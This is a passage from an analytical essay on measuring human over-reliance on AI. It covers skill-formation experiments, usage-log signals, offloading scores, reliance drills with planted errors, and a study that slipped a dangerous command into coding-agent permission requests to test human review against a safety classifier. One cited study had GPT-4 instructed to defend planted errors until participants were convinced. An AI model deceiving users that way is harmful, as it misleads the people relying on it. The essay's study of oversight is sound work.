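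The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

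The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives a smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI group's scores were furthest behind on debugging, the skill a developer needs to find faults in AI-written code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug.

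More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the gap appeared at every experience level. Experienced professionals can therefore also fail to learn a skill when they use AI to get through unfamiliar work.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
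|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

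Developers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the more capable or curious ones may have asked more questions. To test whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to assign people to do it. Each row also covers only two to seven developers, so one unusual person could change the average considerably.

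The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it does not show how much either group would have known months later. It also does not show that the AI group had become dependent on the assistant, since none of them knew Trio beforehand. They missed a chance to learn it, and a developer who misses enough such chances may eventually be unable to work without the assistant.

The participants used a chat assistant and had to think about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less from coding agents, which require fewer questions. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

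Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the developers in the group without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. An employer who tests staff without AI would need a similar check, because secret use would make their unaided skill look better than it is.

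### Outages as natural experiments

An outage takes a tool away from everyone at once, including people who would never volunteer for a test. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study share trading. It compared trading during each outage with trading in the same shares at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The study was not about skill, but a company could use the same method to see how an outage affects its developers' work.

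To judge whether a fall in output during an outage reflects dependence, researchers need figures from before the AI system was introduced. Suppose a customer-support agent resolved 10 problems a day before getting an AI assistant and resolves 12 with it. If she resolves 11 during an outage, she has probably learned something from the assistant, because that is still more than she did before she had it. If she resolves only 9, she may have become dependent.

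Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence of learning in *Generative AI at work*, a field study of customer-support agents at a large company. The agents resolved 15% more problems on average with an AI assistant, and less skilled agents gained most. During outages, agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains. They may have learned by remembering the replies it suggested, since support agents deal with similar problems repeatedly. Clinicians in Kenya also made fewer initial errors over time while using an AI tool that checked their decisions. Neither result rules out losses in other work. For example, a doctor who waits for an AI tool to draw a box around a polyp may learn little about where to look.

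One study found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had no systematic short-run effect on the overall output of more experienced developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and only small negative effects on their routine work. ChatGPT had been available for only about four months before the ban, so these developers had little time to lose skills or reorganise their work. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, warns that a brief observation period can miss broader effects, because software projects go through repeated rounds of design, coding, testing and feedback.

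### Practice without AI

Pilots keep up their manual flying so they can take over when automation fails, and several doctors want their profession to do something similar. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Two other correspondents, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, recommend such sessions for trainees, along with structured assessments of competence. Nobody has yet shown that these measures preserve doctors' skills, and Mori told Lenharo that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

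The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that days without AI are enough to preserve skills. Doctors in the study performed 47% of the colonoscopies in the second period without AI, which is far more unaided practice than most proposals would provide. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, this practice did not prevent it.

One reason may be that doctors usually don't find out which adenomas they missed, whereas pilots see immediately when they have mishandled a simulated engine failure. Doctors could practise on recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas, which would let them learn from their mistakes without withholding a useful tool from patients. If AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, as in the pooled trials, about eight more patients in every 100 will leave with all their adenomas undetected when doctors practise without it. The difference may be smaller in ordinary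 care, where many studies have found no benefit from AI.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This is feasible for a large department but not for most individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before introducing AI and another 820 afterwards. With 100 in each period, a doctor's detection rate could easily change by 10 percentage points by chance.

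*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that tested remedies on 704 people practising a basic skill, fraction arithmetic. Most had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request, while a control group had no AI. Between exercises, some participants received feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47), and they did better on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51).

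A reward for working independently made no detectable difference. Participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they used no AI or asked it only for general guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they asked for the full answer. They may have asked for answers because they didn't realise how little they were learning, in which case telling them so would help more than awarding points.

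Restricting the assistant can also help. Maier and colleagues describe a field experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted ChatGPT did better in mathematics practice but worse in a later exam than students without AI. A version that gave hints instead of full answers prevented the loss. However, restrictions can discourage weaker learners, and people can get round them if another assistant is available. It is unclear whether feedback or hints would help experienced professionals keep skills they already have.

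Assessing trainees without AI would at least show supervisors who needs more teaching, but knowing that a test is coming may not be enough to make trainees learn. Shen and Tamkin's participants knew they would face a quiz but were also told to work as fast as they could, and those with AI still learned less. Junior developers are in a similar position when they have a deadline on Friday and an assessment in six months.

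## What usage logs can show

Tests without AI measure what people can still do alone, but few organisations could run them every month. Usage logs are easier to collect because an AI tool can store what it produced, what the user did next and when. But the same log is often consistent with both good judgement and blind acceptance. In the 100-question example, users A and B had the same agreement rate, although B judged the advice far better.

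### Common signals

To interpret an agreement rate, a reviewer needs to know the right answers and what the user would have answered alone. Suppose a radiologist is right 79% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The radiologist and the AI will agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions even if she never looks at its answers.

Overrides show that a user sometimes rejects the tool's advice, but not whether the rejected advice was wrong. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor who overrides it in 2% of cases may have caught every error or rejected only good advice. A reviewer has to check accepted cases as well as overridden ones, because any errors the doctor missed are among the accepted cases. The log may also omit refusals if staff can ignore an alert without clicking anything.

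Edits are slightly better evidence of attention, but a doctor can tidy the first paragraph of an AI-drafted letter and miss a wrong dose in the third. An unedited letter may have needed no changes. In both cases, the reviewer needs an independent list of the draft's errors to compare with the doctor's edits.

The time before acceptance is most informative when it is very short. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word discharge letter takes 75 seconds to read. A doctor who signs it five seconds after it appears can't have read it all. A four-minute gap proves much less, since she may have been on the phone. The reviewer needs the length of the text, the moment it appeared and some sign that the doctor was using that window. The reviewer should also compare similar cases, because an experienced nurse may need only two seconds to judge a familiar alert.

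Copying an AI system's output is weak evidence of over-reliance unless the reviewer knows where the text went. A lawyer may paste an AI-written paragraph into a contract unread, or paste it into a search engine to check the cases it cites. Follow-up questions are also ambiguous. The user may be trying to test the answer, but asking the same system whether it is sure is not an independent check. The reviewer needs to see what else the user looked at and whether the answer improved.

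Users also do a lot of checking outside the tool. The AI system's log doesn't record a doctor opening a printed guideline or calling the pharmacist, so a user who checks carefully can appear not to have checked.

### Behaviour during a task

A combination of signals may be more informative than any one of them. Liu and colleagues looked for such combinations in recordings of 77 people from two universities, whose average age was 22. The participants used a version of GPT-4 for three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt: ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word article about sneezing, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had given the model wrong rankings, 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, and had instructed it to defend them.

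For the summary and trip tasks, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in the final answer. Participants did the ranking task once with the AI and once without, and their score depended on how much further their ranking was from the experts' ranking when they used the AI.

Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to record participants' mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. They cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to reduce each window to 64 numbers, and grouped windows whose numbers were similar. They labelled each window with its participant's over-reliance score for the whole task so they could look for groups with unusually high or low scores. They then examined typical windows by hand and described five patterns.

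| Behaviour and task | Participants with high over-reliance | Participants with low over-reliance | Participants in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Copied and pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copied and pasted 1–3 times a minute and sometimes edited the result | 32 |
| Reading the task first (summary, trip) | Pattern absent | Scrolled steadily through the task page at the start | 22 (summary), 13 (trip) |
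| Returning to the AI's answer (ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read it, then ranked a series of items alone | 25 |
| Moving around the text (summary) | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Placed the cursor precisely and made small changes | 34 |
| Pausing before a question (ranking) | Paused for a long time, then wrote and revised a question to the AI | Pattern absent | 9 |

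The strength of these associations is unclear because Liu and colleagues give no correlation coefficient or error rate for any pattern. They found 154 groups of 60-second windows and kept 54 in which the scores of new participants resembled those of the participants used to form the group. Of these 54, 18 had significantly high or low over-reliance scores and 36 did not. Neighbouring windows share 59 seconds of behaviour, so thousands of them provide much less evidence than thousands of independent observations would. One of the tests for keeping a group required only that the difference between old and new participants was not statistically significant, which is easy to pass with little data.

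The link between copying and over-reliance is partly a result of how over-reliance was measured. The score for the trip counted planted errors in the final text, and anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. Pasting would be a weaker sign of over-reliance in work where the user checks the document afterwards or already knows the content well, as a solicitor knows a standard clause.

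The pauses are more surprising, because stopping to question an answer looks like good practice. Participants in this group asked sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and still ended up with the AI's ranking. One discussed the disagreement with GPT and wrote that "it convinced me". But the model had been instructed to justify its errors, so questioning it could not expose them. Questioning an assistant that sometimes admits a mistake might be associated with lower over-reliance. The pattern also comes from only nine people.

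Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation and lack of knowledge could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. They told participants to use the AI for the tasks and warned that they might cut the pay of anyone who did not take part seriously. A young person planning an imaginary holiday under those conditions has little reason to check an admission price. A professional who is responsible for the result may behave differently, so an employer would have to test the patterns on its own staff's work before using them.

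### How much work the AI replaces

Coding agents make agreement even harder to interpret, because a developer may accept a single suggestion that replaces a morning's work. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure instead how much of a task the AI took over. They calculate the score in four stages:

1. Software records the user's mouse and keyboard actions and takes screenshots. A language model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as "test the timer" or "edit the page layout".
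2. A language model identifies the steps in which the user had help from AI.
3. For each of those steps, the model writes the sequence of steps that an average person would have needed without AI.
4. The researchers put these sequences in place of the AI-assisted steps and compare the two lists.

The formula is

Offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

where n is the number of steps the user actually took and m is the estimated number without AI. A score of 0 means that AI saved no steps, and a score close to 1 means that it saved nearly all of them.

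Suppose a developer adds a login page in ten steps, eight alone and two with AI. Without AI, the two assisted steps would have taken four and six steps, making the total 8 + 4 + 6 = 18, so her score is (18 − 10) ÷ 18, or 0.44. A second developer gets the same help but also runs six tests of her own. She takes 16 steps instead of 24, and her score is 0.33. The lower score is reasonable because she did a larger share of the work herself, but it would have been the same if she had spent those six steps choosing colours instead of testing.

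The result depends heavily on the imagined steps. In one recording, a developer clicked to accept all the AI's changes for making an app fit a phone screen. The model replaced this one step with nine, including finding the right files, rewriting the layout, testing it at several screen sizes and saving the changes with a description. In the formula, writing that description counts as much as rewriting the layout. The formula also assumes an average user, although an expert might have needed four steps and a beginner might have given up.

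Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 participants to rate five of these replacements from their own work. Participants agreed that more than 60% were reasonable, disagreed with about 15%, and were neutral on the rest. The scores also changed little when the researchers used another model or reworded some of the steps, which shows that the calculation is stable but doesn't establish that the scores are accurate.

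For the main test, 40 experienced freelance developers each built one of four small web apps, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Padmakumar and colleagues expected the developers with less time to rely more on AI, and the one-hour group did have a higher average reliance score, at 0.451 compared with 0.308 (p = 0.018).

The share of the final code that the researchers could trace to AI was also higher with one hour (15.2%) than with four (5.2%), but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072). The test therefore doesn't establish that the offloading score is the better measure. Time pressure is also an imperfect way to test these measures, because earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether it makes people rely more on automation.

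The score showed a difference between the groups that a count of AI use would miss. The one-hour group averaged 17 AI-assisted steps and the four-hour group 18, but a rough calculation from the group averages suggests that each of these steps replaced about eight human steps in the one-hour group and about five in the four-hour group. Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly more often (25.6% of interactions, compared with 11.9%) and ignored it less often (15.6%, compared with 22.8%).

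A high offloading score means that AI did much of the work, which may be what the user wanted. To find out when it might be a problem, Padmakumar and colleagues asked each developer ten questions about how their own app worked and had a language model grade the answers against the code. Developers with higher scores understood their apps slightly less well (correlation −0.145). A correlation of this size would account for about 2% of the variation in understanding, and with 40 developers it could easily be due to chance.

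The correlation was much stronger, at −0.440, when the researchers left out 11 developers who had moderate to high scores and understood their apps well. But they chose these 11 by their position on the graph, and removing people who contradict a trend always strengthens it. The 11 may still have used AI differently from the others. Five of them said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning the app in a long exchange with the model. Among seven developers with high scores and poor understanding, four said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time. Some developers interviewed from this group had not known their apps had certain features.

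An employer could use the offloading score to decide which developers to ask about their code, but the score alone would not be enough to conclude that a developer had handed too much work to the AI.

### How much of the text remains

For writing, a simpler approach is to compare the AI's draft with the final document. One common measure counts the words a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other:

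Similarity = 1 − word changes ÷ words in the longer text

Suppose an AI tool drafts a 200-word discharge letter with one wrong number in a drug dose. One doctor rewrites 40 words to make the letter friendlier but leaves the dose unchanged, so the final letter is 80% similar to the draft. Another corrects only the dose, so the similarity is 99.5%. By this measure, the second doctor looks more reliant on the AI, although she fixed the important error. Restoring a missing "null" in "null demyelination" would also barely change the similarity, but it would reverse the finding.

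Software can also compare the meaning of texts by converting each one into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. This catches paraphrases that a word count would miss. But it can rate two sentences as nearly identical when one says a patient has a condition and the other says the patient does not, so it is a poor way to find dangerous errors.

Similarity between the final document and the AI's draft does not show who had the ideas either. One of Liu's participants with low over-reliance already knew what they wanted to say and used GPT to check the word count and correct small grammatical mistakes. A text corrected this way may match the AI's last version almost exactly, but it will also closely match what the writer first typed. A reviewer should therefore compare the final document with the user's notes and prompts as well as the AI's output. If the document resembles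 only the AI's version, the AI probably supplied most of the wording, though the user may have read every line.

Comparing many people's documents can suggest that they are contributing less of their own judgement, for example if letters from different lawyers become more alike after a firm adopts an AI tool. Much legal writing was already repetitive, so the firm would need to compare these letters with ones of the same kind from before the change. It might also decide that more uniform letters are an improvement.

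### Whether the AI changed the decision

Where users make a yes-or-no decision, it helps to record their answer both before and after the advice. Campagner and colleagues start from the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. From these they calculate several measures, including an influence index:

Influence index = chance-adjusted agreement after the advice − chance-adjusted agreement before it

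The adjustment removes the agreement expected if two people answered independently. In the 100-question example, each user agreed with the AI on 78 questions before seeing its answers and on 94 afterwards. If half of all answers were "yes", chance would produce 50% agreement. The adjusted figure would rise from (0.78 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.56 to (0.94 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.88, an influence of 0.32. The index is the same for both users because it measures how much their agreement with the AI rose, regardless of whether their new answers were correct.

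It therefore needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy. Campagner and colleagues divide the odds of an error without AI by the odds of an error with AI, so values above 1 mean fewer errors with AI.

| Study | Agreement with the AI | Influence index | Odds of error without AI ÷ odds with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| X-ray | 72% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | 79% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
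| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | 71% | 0.00 | 1.06 |

The X-ray readers often changed their answers and halved their odds of error, while the MRI readers mostly kept the answers they started with. A hospital that looked only at agreement would think the two groups had used the AI in much the same way. The MRI readers were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time, so the two would have agreed 67% of the time without any influence. Their actual agreement was only slightly higher, at 71%.

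These results call for some caution. Most of the AI systems were simulated, and the X-ray study had only 84 pairs of decisions, from seven orthopaedists who each read 12 images. The MRI index of zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's subgroup values, which range from 0.03 to 0.18. The endoscopy study supplied 12,000 of the paper's 15,000 decisions, so the overall averages mainly describe that study.

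Campagner and colleagues also offer a single score for appropriate reliance, which takes confidence into account. If the user and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the user becomes more confident after seeing the advice, on the reasoning that good advice should reassure people even when it doesn't change their answer. But this lowers the scores of people who were already sure. Suppose an MRI reader made every final decision correctly but her confidence never changed. She and the AI would both have been right from the start in about 63% of cases, none of which would count, so she would score only 0.37. The score expected by chance is about 0.55, on the assumption that confidence rises half of the time. The actual MRI score of 0.28 may therefore partly reflect steady confidence, and it would be unfair to attribute its whole gap from chance to poor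 use of the AI.

Ordinary usage logs rarely include the user's answer from before they saw the AI's. A hospital could ask its doctors to record that first answer in a sample of cases, perhaps one in 50, and compare it with their final decision. Doctors may think harder in those cases than in the rest, so the sample could make their use of AI look better than it is.

### More freedom and more interruptions

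The ambiguity is greatest when users change several habits at the same time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. Users could also let it run without asking and interrupt it when they wanted to. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

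Anthropic concluded from the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent. They let it work and stepped in when something needed attention, instead of approving every step. Taken alone, the rise in automatic approval looks like complacency, while more frequent interruptions suggest greater vigilance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the same findings less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only four percentage points.

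Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but so are several others. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which require more direction, as the company points out. The tool's default setting also pushed beginners towards approving each step, so some may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred.

People who reach 750 sessions are unusual, too. The comparison included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months after that date. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, rather than coming to prefer it with experience. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to tell which. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each, so it would be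 of limited use for this.

Interruptions could rise while the total number of objections fell. Users who have turned off approval requests can object only by interrupting, whereas users who approve each step can object by refusing a request. Users approve 97% of these requests, though, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The reasons for interrupting also weaken the evidence that users were vigilant. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. That rate might be enough if the agent seldom went wrong. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify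 the reasons, and the records do not include mistakes that nobody noticed.

Data from Anthropic's own staff have a similar gap. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The better results suggest that people intervened less because they had less need to. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so an error that neither Claude nor the user noticed could have counted as a success.

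In Anthropic's data on agents built by its customers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each action is less practical when a task has hundreds, so the lower figure does not show that people were careless about difficult work. Some customers may also have reviewed the finished result, but Anthropic could not see whether they did.

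Changes to a product can make old and new logs impossible to compare. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Before then, if a session had no approval requests, the user had usually chosen to do without them. Now the user may simply have kept the default. An analyst who missed the change could mistake the drop in approval requests for a sudden collapse in oversight.

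To use usage logs as evidence of over-reliance, a reviewer would have to know when the agent went wrong and whether the user stepped in. Two users could each interrupt 9% of turns, but one could be supervising well and catching most serious errors while the other interrupts mainly out of impatience and misses them all.

### Privacy and surveillance at work

Logs that record more of how a person checks AI output also record more of their other activity. The offloading score requires keystrokes and screenshots, which can capture passwords, private messages and patients' records. Participants in both academic studies agreed to take part and were paid. An employee whose manager proposes the same recording may not feel free to refuse, and patients and clients whose details appear on the screen may never find out about it.

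Protecting privacy makes the results harder to check. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying customer records, so they relied largely on Claude's classifications, which they tested against internal data where possible. They found that Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when nobody was involved. To help keep customers anonymous, they also left out groups of actions that too few customers had performed, which can hide rare and dangerous uses.

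Employers should be especially careful about judging individuals. Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 employees over-rely on AI, and a behavioural pattern correctly flags 7 of them. If it also flags 20% of the other 90, the firm will have a list of 25 people, 18 of whom do not over-rely on AI. Liu and colleagues did not measure these error rates, so nobody knows whether their patterns would do better.

People will also adapt to whatever the employer measures. Employees can change a few harmless words if managers count edits, or leave a letter open without reading it if managers time the gap before a signature. The log would then look better without any improvement in checking, and the firm would lose a signal that might have been useful before anyone had a reason to manipulate it.

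A firm can make many improvements without identifying anyone. If staff across a department sign one type of letter within five seconds, the department can check a sample of those letters for errors. To find such patterns, it can use the length of each letter and the time before signing, without recording keystrokes. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that people could use the offloading score to reflect on their own habits. For that purpose, the software could keep the detailed recording on the employee's computer, show the score only to them and then delete the recording.

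## Testing users with planted errors

Usage logs rarely record which accepted answers were wrong. An employer that plants a mistake in the AI's output knows what the user should catch. Researchers planted errors in the trial with physicians in Pakistan, but the patients were hypothetical. In real work, someone also has to stop the mistake from reaching a patient or client.

### Reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues call such a test a reliance drill, and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They propose a procedure that an organisation could follow:

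1. Choose a task that staff can do well unaided, and decide what kind of mistake would make the AI's answer worse than theirs.
2. Alter the AI output, either by editing it or by instructing the model to include a mistake.
3. Record whether the user reports the mistake or tries to act on it.
4. Stop the altered output before it does harm, and restore the correct version.
5. Decide on a response. This might start with a warning and move on to a course in safe use for people who keep missing mistakes. If many people miss them, the organisation could add other checks or, in an extreme case, remove the AI.

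If over-reliance is defined to include only cases where people would have done better alone, the drill should use tasks in which the user knows enough to catch the planted errors.

In their medical example, an AI system drafts replies to patients' emails, and doctors can edit the drafts or send them as they are. About one draft in a thousand contains a small but medically important planted mistake. If a doctor tries to send it, the software can block the message and tell her what was wrong. Most of these emails aren't urgent, and a doctor can suspend the drills when one is. If many doctors miss the mistakes, the organisation might run a training course.

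At that rate, a doctor who sends 40 such emails a day would meet a planted error about once every five working weeks. Hunter and colleagues chose a situation where the software can easily intercept the mistake. For work such as nuclear command and control, where misleading an operator even once is too dangerous, they would run drills only in a training environment. People may behave differently there because they know their answers have no real consequences.

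Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial with about 150 medical students but did not run it. One group would answer questions unaided, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. If the third group scored lower overall than the second, the likely reason would be that the drills had made students too suspicious of good advice.

An organisation running drills would need a similar safeguard, because a doctor can pass every drill by rewriting every draft. The organisation should also check how often she rejects drafts that were correct.

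### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airport security has used a form of planted error for many years. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspection. Many airports now use software that inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The software also tells screeners when they have missed a fictional item, as *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes.

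These screeners search bags rather than check AI advice, but they too look for something rare during real work. Their scores also give some indication of how they handle real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

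However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fictional ones. An airport can therefore use the scores to compare screeners, but the scores are higher than the share of real threats that screeners catch. The scores also rose over the four years, either because screeners became more skilled or because they came to recognise the images.

Some of the fictional threats look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners images from one airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to spot. The overall effect was small. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%.

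The evidence that fictional threats improve detection comes mainly from the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In one, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either all or half of which contained a T, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

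When students looked for two letters of the alphabet, the added displays mostly helped them find the one that appeared more often in those displays. Planting wrong doses in AI-drafted letters might therefore make doctors better at noticing wrong doses but no better at noticing a missing symptom.

Becker and colleagues concluded that added targets help mainly by making targets seem more common. In the version of the first experiment where every added display contained a T, planted Ts outnumbered the others by 50 to 25. Hunter's one planted draft in a thousand would be far too few to have this effect. If an AI tool makes mistakes in 2% of drafts, the planted ones would raise the rate to only 2.1%. Drills this rare could still help if the warning after a failure makes people more careful, but the airport research doesn't establish that separate effect.

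Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the software, compared with those that had not. The airports that adopted it may also have made other changes, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the fictional threats contributed because performance data are classified.

Keeping the tests secret is another practical problem. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests that local staff ran at American airports with real objects. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials thought that the local tests had not stayed secret, partly because airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. In a hospital, a doctor who discovers a planted error could quickly warn the whole department.

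### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people check the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's usage data had shown that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action, but rejected 39% of the plans in which the agent set out what it intended to do. Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. The rejected plans give this interpretation some support, since they show that users are willing to say no. But a plan gives users more to disagree with, and a careful user might also approve 97% of commands if nearly all were harmless.

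To measure checking directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

Only 143 testers (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

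Complacency would explain that fall, and the experiments with doctors could not provide this kind of evidence. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for each tester at random. If it waited until late in some sessions, the testers who had reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Random timing would distinguish that explanation from complacency.

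Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action. Readers can calculate from the published totals how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands. Blocking a command whenever either the classifier or the tester objected would have raised this to only 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%.

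Anthropic responded by moving the routine check from the user to the classifier. A week after publishing the results, it made auto mode the default on several plans. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode will have given them less practice at reviewing, so it would be worth repeating the test on users who have spent months in that mode.

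### How far the result applies

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have read dangerous commands less carefully than a developer who could lose a week's work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners described similar habits at work. They said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Developers therefore probably also approve many dangerous commands in their own code, though 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share they would catch. Even if they caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

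Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script, for example, can look routine whatever the script contains. Clearer requests might help people who read the command but could not interpret it, while people who never read it would need fewer requests or some other check. Anthropic's study does not show how many testers were in each group.

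Anthropic also had a product to support. The developer Simon Willison reports that an Anthropic employee had told a conference audience a month earlier that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The vendor, not Anthropic, recorded what the testers did, which reduces the scope for biased counting. But Anthropic does not say whether it had developed the classifier using similar commands. If it had, the 89% figure would be too high. Software that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this study.

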